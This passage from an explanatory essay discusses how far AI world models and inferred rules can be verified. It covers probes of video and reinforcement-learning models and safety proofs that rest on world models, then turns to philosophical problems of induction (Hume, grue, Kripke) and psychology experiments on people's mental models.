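The learner also can't be sure that training has reached the optimum. An encoding with a correlation of 0.85 between frames could be perfect if ρ is 0.85 or flawed if ρ is 0.9. The learner could expose the flaw by finding a better encoding, but failing to find one would not rule it out.

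Agreement among trained models doesn't prove that they are accurate either. *world2vec* (2026) reports close agreement even when the noise level was too low for a linear map to recover the true state. The models may have all learned the same nonlinear version of that state. Stronger noise in the hidden state made linear recovery possible because, like random actions, it produces more varied data.

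Prediction is easier to check. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider had a model predict several steps ahead from its own predictions, then compared the result with the model's encoding of what the sensors later recorded. A model that follows the world exactly scores 100 percent on this measure, which they call *latent rollout consistency*. In one test, a cart had to swing a pole upright. TD-MPC2, a system trained partly on rewards, scored 97.4 percent after ten steps when it received the true positions and velocities, but 29.6 percent when it received three camera frames instead.

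Much of the missing information was velocity, which a single image doesn't contain. Supplying the true velocities along with the three frames raised the score to 80.8 percent.

Systems trained on rewards could succeed at their tasks despite such poor predictions. To find out how, the researchers removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that had learned from rewards and planned with its dynamics alone. The camera-based versions then performed much worse on the cart and on a pendulum. The removed parts had evidently compensated for bad dynamics, so success at a task is weak evidence of an accurate world model.

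A high score over a short period is not enough to verify a model either. With camera images, LeWM, which learns without rewards, scored 96.7 percent after ten steps but earned only 151 points on the cart task, compared with 757 when it received the true state. The task requires swinging up a pole, which takes much longer than ten steps, and small errors accumulate.

### Physics inside video generators

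Several research groups have used probes to look for physical information in networks trained on video. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate a video by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. To get activations for existing clips, they ran this process approximately backwards, from the finished video to noise. They trained linear probes on these activations to distinguish physically possible clips from impossible ones, such as one in which an object vanishes.

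The probes on the generator WAN-1.3B were right for 81.27 percent of clips on average, compared with 71.36 percent for those on one version of V-JEPA 2, a JEPA trained on video. Probes on the compressed videos that the generators take as input did no better than chance, so the information became linearly readable only inside the generators.

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, published a different ranking the same month. They compared linear probes with attentive probes, which can combine information from different moments in the clip. Their scores count a pair or group of clips as correct only if the probe gets the whole set right:

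| Test | Probe | V-JEPA | LTX-Video (a generator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal video pairs | Linear | 47.5% | 50.2% |
| Minimal video pairs | Attentive | 95.0% | 83.0% |
| IntPhys2 | Linear | 48.4% | 49.7% |
| IntPhys2 | Attentive | 64.7% | 48.4% |

With linear probes, the generator was slightly ahead, as in the other study, though on IntPhys2 the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. With attentive probes, V-JEPA was clearly ahead. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. But an attentive probe may compute some of what it appears to find in the model, as the two-layer probes did in Othello.

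Asking whether a clip is possible is also a crude test. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (*Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, 2026) used a simulator to produce videos with known speeds, momenta and strengths of gravity. Linear probes could read these quantities from the activations of three video generators. The researchers then had the generators produce videos of a ball that would normally roll left, and pushed the activations along a probe's direction for rightward motion. This reversed the ball more often than a text instruction did, which is causal evidence that the generators use the direction of motion. The researchers could not get the same method to work for other quantities.

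Some networks may not have a separate variable for each physical quantity. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), which studied V-JEPA 2 and another video encoder, reports that changing the decoded direction of motion required changing dozens of dimensions together. This suggests that the encoders don't use compact variables like those in a physics engine, which makes it harder to inspect or control a model one variable at a time.

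Kneifl and colleagues note that their probes read physical states but don't test whether the right law connects them. Similarly, accurate orbits did not show that a model had learned Newton's law. Yuan et al. (2026) tested the generators themselves in *LikePhys* and found that video diffusion models still struggle with complex and chaotic motion, although larger models do better. In all of these tests, the researchers already knew which events were possible or what the true quantities were.

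### Safety guarantees that depend on a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose making a world model part of a safety proof. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Other people or programs can check the proof.

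Such a proof can cover situations that nobody has tested, but only if the world model is right about them. If red lights cause the slowing in the model of the car, a verifier could produce a valid proof that the car stops at every red light without braking, but the real car would still crash.

Oreskes and colleagues' objection applies here too, because no number of successful predictions can verify a model of an open physical system. A planner may also exploit the model's errors, as in the simulated task with the door.

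One reply is that the world model can give a range of possible outcomes instead of an exact prediction, and the proof can require every outcome in that range to be safe. In the terms used for games, such a model has to be complete, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen. It doesn't have to be sound, because including impossible outcomes only makes the system more cautious.

Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second, and its brakes normally slow it by 3 to 4 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice this rate, or between 0.5 and 0.67 metres. A conservative model could assume a rate of only 2, which gives a stopping distance of 1 metre. If the robot always keeps more than 1 metre from people, small errors in the model of its brakes don't matter.

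As with the sealed machine, observations alone can support completeness. If the robot stops within 1 metre in all of 300,000 independent trials, then by the 3/n rule the chance that it needs more than 1 metre is below one in 100,000, with 95 percent confidence. Establishing this limit is much easier than recovering the exact physics of the brakes, and it may well be enough for a robot in a controlled building.

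The bound still applies only to conditions like those in the trials. On spilled oil, the brakes might slow the robot by only 0.5 metres per second every second, and it would need 4 metres to stop. The engineers could widen the safety distance to 4 metres, but then the robot might not be able to work in a narrow aisle. They could instead keep the smaller distance and limit the guarantee to clean floors, but then someone has to make sure the floor is clean.

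## People: whether anyone can be certain of an inferred rule

Physicists have no rulebook for nature either. In a 1981 BBC interview, transcribed in *The Chess Game Analogy* (Nemo's Library, 2016), Richard Feynman compared their work to watching the gods play chess without knowing the rules. The watchers see the board only now and then, and perhaps only a small corner of it. After a while they might notice that a player's only bishop always stays on squares of one colour, and later they might work out that bishops move diagonally, which explains why the colour never changes. ChessBase's *Chess and the laws of physics* likens the second discovery to finding Einstein's theory of gravity after Newton's, because the new law is simpler and explains more.

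Feynman also described a day when the bishop turns up on the other colour. While nobody was watching, the opponent had captured the old bishop, and a pawn had reached the far end of the board and become a new one. Bishops still move diagonally, but the rule that a player's bishop stays on one colour turns out to be false, even if thousands of observations had supported it. The watchers had correctly interpreted what they saw but wrongly expected the pattern to continue, and philosophers have long asked what could justify such an expectation.

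### Hume's argument

David Hume raised the problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs it, applies to the bishop as follows:

1. Every bishop we have watched moved diagonally, so we conclude that the next one will too.
2. This inference assumes that cases we haven't observed resemble those we have. Call this the uniformity principle.
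3. Any argument for the principle must rest either on pure reasoning, as in mathematics, or on experience.
4. Pure reasoning can establish only what it would be contradictory to deny. There is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change its course, so pure reasoning cannot establish the principle.
5. An argument from experience would say that nature has been uniform so far and will therefore remain so. But that step assumes the uniformity principle, so the argument is circular.
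6. No argument supports the principle, so no reasoning leads from the bishops we have watched to the next one.

More observations don't help, because the same argument applies after ten bishops or ten million. Concluding only that the next bishop will *probably* move diagonally doesn't help either, since experience supports that conclusion only if the past is a guide to the future. Hume thought that habit produces such inferences and that no philosophical argument would break the habit, and he didn't want people to stop making them. Scholars still disagree about whether he considered the inferences unjustified or only denied that they come from reasoning.

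John Norton and Samir Okasha reject the idea that all inductive inferences share one principle. Which patterns continue depends on the subject. Having been under 40 on every birthday so far, for example, gives someone no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next. Someone who knows that board games treat all pieces of the same type alike can learn how knights move from a few examples, but would need many more without that knowledge. This account better describes how people learn rules, but the belief about board games also came from experience and relies on further assumptions, so a chain of assumptions replaces Hume's circular justification. Norton thinks the chain ends harmlessly, but it would have to end in something beyond doubt to provide certainty.

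### Green and grue

Even someone who accepts that the future will resemble the past has to decide in which respects. Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 how hard this is by inventing a new predicate. Choose a future time t, such as the start of the year 2100. An object is *grue* if

- someone observes it before t and it is green, or
- nobody observes it before t and it is blue.

Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. Because all these observations happened before 2100, every one of those emeralds is also grue. The same pattern of inference now gives two conclusions:

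| | Using "green" | Using "grue" |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | All observed emeralds are green | All observed emeralds are grue |
| Conclusion | All emeralds are green | All emeralds are grue |
| Colour of an emerald first observed in 2100 | Green | Blue |

The two inferences have the same form and are based on the same emeralds, so a rule that considers only their form cannot favour one over the other. Examining another million emeralds before 2100 would support both conclusions equally.

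What looks simple depends partly on the vocabulary one starts with. One objection to "grue" is that it is artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied with a second predicate, *bleen*, which applies to things that are blue if observed before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise", which also mentions a date. Researchers found a practical example of this in Othello, where the board had a simple encoding in terms of "mine" and "yours" but not "black" and "white".

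Goodman's own answer was that people should prefer predicates with a history of use in successful predictions. That describes what people do, but a word's history is not evidence about emeralds. A chemist could give a better reason to expect green emeralds in 2100. Traces of chromium or vanadium make emeralds green, and the date of observation plays no part. This is a very good reason, but the chemist's law is itself a generalisation from past samples, and someone could invent a version of it that changes in 2100. The sealed machine that follows the even rule for 1,000 letters and then allows anything is the same kind of rival.

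### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke extended the problem to rules that people follow themselves. His *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents an argument that he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, though he doubted that Wittgenstein would have approved of all his formulations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives his example, an operation called *quus*:

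x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose a person has only ever added whole numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the person has always used "plus" to mean quus, an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so the answer should be 5. Even a complete record of every sum the person has ever done would fit both operations.

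The sceptic asks which fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus, without questioning their memory or arithmetic. The person might recall a general instruction, such as "put the two piles together and count the result". But they have counted only a limited number of piles, so the sceptic can reinterpret "count" just as "plus" was reinterpreted. Hume doubted whether anyone can justify a belief about the next case, whereas Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which rule the person was following, so even someone who knew everything about them couldn't identify it.

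The best-known reply is that people mean plus if they are disposed to give the sum when asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out several difficulties with this reply. One is that some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, so a rule that differs from addition only for those numbers fits the same dispositions. Simon Blackburn answers that people may have dispositions they can never show, just as a glass is fragile even on a distant star where nobody will ever strike it. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be exactly the same object there, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers.

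People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If their dispositions fix what they mean, 28 is the right answer to the question as they understand it, and they can never be consistently wrong. Jared Warren proposes counting only the answers people give in normal conditions, when they are sober and rested. Critics respond that a clear-headed person who gives the sum could still be trying to compute quus and failing. Ruling this out seems to require assuming that the person means plus.

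Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about an individual determines which rule that person means, and turns to the community instead. Other people may say that someone means addition if the person's answers agree with theirs often enough. This practice is useful because customers need shopkeepers who add as they do. But the community has also done only finitely many sums, and all of them fit some version of quus with a higher limit than 57. Boghossian adds that the solution seems to undermine itself, because it denies that there are facts about rules while relying on rules for when people may say that someone means addition.

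Others regard meaning plus as a basic fact that nothing simpler explains. Kripke found this desperate, because it leaves unclear how a finite mind could be in a state that settles infinitely many sums. John McDowell thinks the sceptic creates the difficulty by assuming people must interpret a rule before they can follow it. He may well be right about what it is like to follow a rule, but his view gives an outsider no way to find out whether someone means plus or quus.

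David Lewis suggested that plus is the better candidate because it is more natural, while quus joins two different rules with an "or". Any learner needs a similar preference for simple rules, but the learner uses it to find a rule that already exists, whereas for Lewis naturalness helps determine which rule the person is following. Boghossian doubts that a single notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions.

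People testing a chess network can largely avoid this puzzle because they can compare its moves with the rules of chess without deciding which rule the network is following. A move that breaks the rules of chess is illegal whatever the network is disposed to do.

### Rules people make and rules they discover

Anyone unsure whether a player may castle after the king has moved and returned to its original square can check Article 3.8 of the International Chess Federation (FIDE) *Laws of Chess*. An observer without the document might have to watch about 900,000 games to find out.

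A chess rulebook sets out what players may do, so if a player castles after moving the king, the player has made an error and the rule still stands. A law of nature is meant to describe what actually happens, so if a planet departs from the predicted path and the astronomers have left nothing out, the supposed law is false.

If FIDE and all chess players decided tomorrow that a king could castle after moving and returning to its square, that would become the rule. Because agreement partly creates the rules of chess, the community reply to Kripke is much more convincing for chess than it would be for physics. Astronomers once agreed almost unanimously about Newton's law of gravity, but their agreement did not affect how the planets moved.

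English grammar is an intermediate case. English speakers made it without written rules to follow, and linguists still have to infer much of it from examples. They can also ask speakers whether a new sentence sounds right, which is like testing whether the sealed machine accepts a string.

A determined sceptic can doubt even a rule read in the *Laws of Chess*, because the copy might be out of date or the reader might misunderstand the word "moved". A newer copy or an official can correct such errors, which gives enough certainty for ordinary life. Nature has no such authority, so a physicist can only compare a proposed law with more observations.

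### Mercury and the limits of a good record

In 1906, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a law alone. To predict where a planet will be, an astronomer needs a law of gravity and many auxiliary assumptions about the masses of the other planets, how many there are and how the telescope bends light. If the prediction fails, the astronomer can conclude only that the law or at least one of the assumptions is false. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can keep any belief in the face of any evidence if they change enough of their other beliefs. Both arguments lead to *underdetermination*, in which several different theories fit all the available data.

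By the 1840s, Uranus was clearly straying from the path predicted by Newton's law of gravity, published in 1687. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the law and changed an assumption, proposing that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of the place Le Verrier had calculated.

Mercury also departed slightly from its predicted orbit. The point of its orbit closest to the sun moves around the sun by about 574 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets explains about 531 of these, which leaves 43 unexplained. At that rate, the unexplained part takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree.

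Le Verrier reported the discrepancy in 1859 and again proposed an unseen planet, which became known as Vulcan. Several people claimed to have seen it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. In 1894, the American astronomer Asaph Hall changed the law instead. If gravity weakened with distance as 1/r^(2+δ) instead of 1/r², the closest point of a nearly circular orbit would advance by about 180δ degrees on each trip around the sun. Mercury makes about 415 trips per century, so a δ of 0.00000016 gives

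180 × 0.00000016 × 415 × 3,600 ≈ 43 arcseconds

Einstein replaced the law altogether in 1915. In general relativity, the extra advance per orbit, in radians, is

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

G is Newton's constant, M is the mass of the sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's longest diameter, and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury, the formula also gives 43 arcseconds per century, and it contains no number that Einstein could have adjusted to fit.

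A suitable Vulcan, Hall's exponent and Einstein's theory could all account for Mercury's extra motion. Other observations helped astronomers choose between them. Astronomers repeatedly failed to find Vulcan, and Hall's exponent did not fit the moon's motion. Einstein's theory also predicted how much the sun would bend starlight, and measurements during the 1919 solar eclipse supported it.

The episode strongly supports Duhem's view. In 1860, nobody could tell from the discrepancy alone whether the law or an assumption was wrong, and it was sensible to try the strategy that had just led to Neptune's discovery. The episode is weaker evidence for the more radical view that theories can never be decided between using data, since better data did settle this case after more than half a century.

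Newton's law of gravity also shows that a long record of success can't prove a rule exactly true. The law had passed nearly two centuries of tests, many of them on cases Newton had never considered. If Einstein is right, it was slightly wrong for every planet all along, and Mercury was where astronomers could first measure the error. The tests had shown only that any error was small under the conditions tested, which is enough for engineers to keep using the law.

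### Knowing without being certain

Karl Popper accepted Hume's argument but denied that science needs inductive inferences. He held that scientists propose bold laws and try to refute them. A false prediction can refute a law, just as one illegal move shows that a chess network is unsound. A law that survives severe tests is *corroborated*, which describes only how it has performed so far. Wesley Salmon pointed out that this is not enough for practical decisions. An engineer designing a bridge wants to know which law will hold next year. Past tests cannot settle that, since the claim that all emeralds are grue has survived the same tests as the claim that all emeralds are green. Treating past survival as a reason to trust a law in future brings back Hume's problem, because it is itself an inductive inference.

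Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, still defends a falsificationist outlook as a guide for researchers. Every explanation leaves out some causes because there are so many, and scientists who expect this will treat their explanations as provisional. Heck recommends formal models and preregistration (publishing a plan for a study before carrying it out). These habits help people find their errors sooner, but they don't resolve the engineer's question.

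Bayesian reasoning does assign probabilities to the future, but these depend on where one starts. Suppose an observer thinks that each bishop's move has the same unknown chance of being diagonal, and initially considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n diagonal moves in a row, the probability that the next k moves will all be diagonal is

(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that a pattern will hold in the next observation. After an observer has seen 1,000 bishop moves, all diagonal, the probability that the next will be diagonal is 99.9 percent. Under the same assumptions, the probability that the next 1,000 will all be diagonal is only about 50 percent, and it falls to zero as the number of future moves grows without limit. The observer can therefore become almost sure about the next move and still assign zero probability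 to the true rule that bishops always move diagonally.

This happens because the starting assumption spread the probability over infinitely many chances and gave no weight to exactly 1. Suppose the observer instead gives the strict rule a prior probability of 1 percent and spreads the other 99 percent evenly. After n diagonal moves, the probability of the strict rule is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/(n + 1))

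This rises to 91 percent after 1,000 moves and 99 percent after 10,000, approaching 100 percent without ever reaching it. Bayesian convergence, like Horning's proof about grammars, requires the true hypothesis to start with a nonzero probability. It also requires data that distinguish the candidates. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give the same probability to everything anyone can observe before 2100, so someone who starts out thinking "grue" twice as likely as "green" will still think so in 2099.

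Hans Reichenbach argued that induction is worth using even though it may fail. If the frequency of an event settles down in the long run, someone who keeps projecting the observed frequency will eventually come close to the right value. If it never settles down, there is no right value for any method to find. But many other methods would also come close eventually, and the argument puts no limit on how long this takes. As with the learners in Gold's theorem, knowing that a method will eventually succeed isn't enough to tell whether it already has.

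Under *reliabilism*, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable method, even if the believer cannot show that the method is reliable. This allows induction to support itself. Induction has worked well so far, so by induction it will continue to work. But bad methods can support themselves too. People who always expect patterns to break could argue that their method has nearly always failed, so it is about to succeed. A reliabilist replies that only one of these methods really is reliable. If that is correct, people can know that bishops move diagonally without being able to prove that they know it. But knowing a rule in this sense does not verify it, so it is not enough for someone who wants to check the rule.

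*Fallibilism* holds that people can know something without being certain of it. It must be true and they must have good grounds for believing it, but those grounds don't have to rule out every possibility of error. Some philosophers object that "I know it, but I may be wrong" sounds like a contradiction. The alternative is to say that nobody knows that bread is nourishing or that the sun will rise, which seems much harder to accept.

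Fallibilism doesn't imply that every well-supported belief is knowledge. An astronomer in 1850 had excellent grounds for thinking that Newton's law was exactly true, but didn't know it, because the law isn't exactly true. Introspection could not have revealed the error. The astronomer could still have known that the law gave the positions of the known planets to within a small error, which remains true under Einstein's theory. A claim that includes its range and margin of error is less impressive than a universal law, but it is much more likely to hold up as new evidence comes in.

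### How accurate people's own models are

These arguments apply even to perfect reasoners. Real people also have errors in their models that they could find but usually don't.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 with everyday objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their design:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
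2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items and rated their understanding again.
4. They answered a question that required knowing how the item works, read an expert's explanation, and gave further ratings.

People's first ratings of their own understanding were around the middle of the scale, according to the psychologist Steven Sloman, whom Cook interviewed in *You Do Not Think Alone*. The ratings fell once people had tried to write an explanation. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so it is more than general overconfidence.

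One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI about.

The experiment measures people's confidence in their explanations. It doesn't directly measure how well they can predict what a zipper will do, which most people can do very well. Predicting what a zipper will do without being able to explain it is like predicting an orbit without knowing the law of gravity. The experiment also suggests an easy test of understanding, because writing a mechanism down reveals missing steps that people overlook when they feel they understand it.

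In *Wormholes in virtual space* (2017), Warren, Rothman and colleagues studied a model that people use without having to explain it. They built an 11-by-11-metre virtual hedge maze, which people explored by walking around a real room in a headset. The maze had a home position and eight objects, such as a cactus and a bookcase, and people could see only one object at a time.

One version was an ordinary maze, and the other contained two invisible "wormholes". When people walked through a wormhole, the program moved them 6 or 10 metres to another part of the maze and turned the surroundings by 90 degrees, so no flat map can correctly show such a maze. The views at the two ends matched, so people saw no jump.

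Twenty people learned the wormhole maze and 19 learned the ordinary one. They explored for eight minutes and then practised walking from home to each object, along paths without wormholes, until they could find it within 30 seconds. About half of each group then had to find routes between objects inside the maze. The others walked to one object, and then the hedges and all the objects disappeared. They had to walk straight to where they remembered another object being.

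| | Ordinary maze | Wormhole maze |
|---|---|---|
| Practice trials needed per object | 1.61 | 1.77 |
| Trials using the wormhole route, or the matching route in the ordinary maze | 28% | 84% |
| Average error of shortcuts between objects near wormholes | 4° | 37° |

The wormhole maze was about as easy to learn as the ordinary one, and people made good use of its shorter routes. But their shortcuts were off by an average of 37 degrees, close to the 45 degrees expected of someone relying entirely on the path through the wormhole. The same people had walked from home to these objects without a mistake. They behaved as though an object was in one place when they set out from home and in another when they set out from the bookcase.

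Nobody in this experiment reported anything odd about the space. In a second experiment with 11 people, the average error was 42 degrees, and in 66 percent of cases people's shortcuts put two neighbouring objects in the wrong order. Only one person mentioned "wrinkles" in the environment.

Warren and colleagues conclude that people don't store a single map with consistent coordinates. They propose that people store a *labelled graph* instead, a network of places and paths with a rough length for each path and a rough angle for each junction. These lengths and angles need not fit together on a flat surface. Other researchers still dispute whether a flat but distorted map could explain the same shortcuts. The groups were also small, and the first experiment's results excluded 13 further people because they failed to learn their maze.

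The result also may not apply everywhere. Peer, Nadar and Epstein review evidence that people in large open spaces behave as if they had a consistent map, while people in mazes do not. The participants were partly right about what they had experienced, since the wormholes did provide short paths, but they never noticed that the distances and angles were impossible together. Similarly, the taxi network did well on ordinary trips even though its routes implied impossible streets.

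In *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality*, Barenholtz argues that brains contain no model of the world. This opposes a view that goes back to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who described perception as unconscious inference, in which the brain works out which state of the world best explains the signals from the senses. This would explain why a sheet of paper looks white both indoors and in sunlight, although the light reaching the eye is very different. The brain would be estimating a property of the paper that stays the same. Supporters also point to individual neurons that respond to edges, and others that respond to both the photograph and the written name of a particular film star.

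Barenholtz replies that the brain's purpose is to produce useful behaviour. If the signals contain enough information to reconstruct the world, the brain could use that information to guide action directly, without building a copy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar point when he called the world "its own best model". Barenholtz says that a language model produces one word at a time and feeds each word back in to produce the next, and that the brain treats its experiences and actions in much the same way. How far away a door looks would then be a cue for how to walk through it rather than a measurement on an inner map.

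This is plausible for a door in plain view, but harder to apply to the people in the virtual maze, who had to walk towards an object after everything except the ground had vanished. In the ordinary maze, their average error was only 4 degrees, although individual attempts varied widely, so they must have kept some information about where things were. Barenholtz could say that they had stored ways of moving rather than a picture of the maze. But if those ways of moving preserve the lengths of paths and the angles between them, and people can combine them into shortcuts they have never walked, then what they stored has much of what others mean by a world model.
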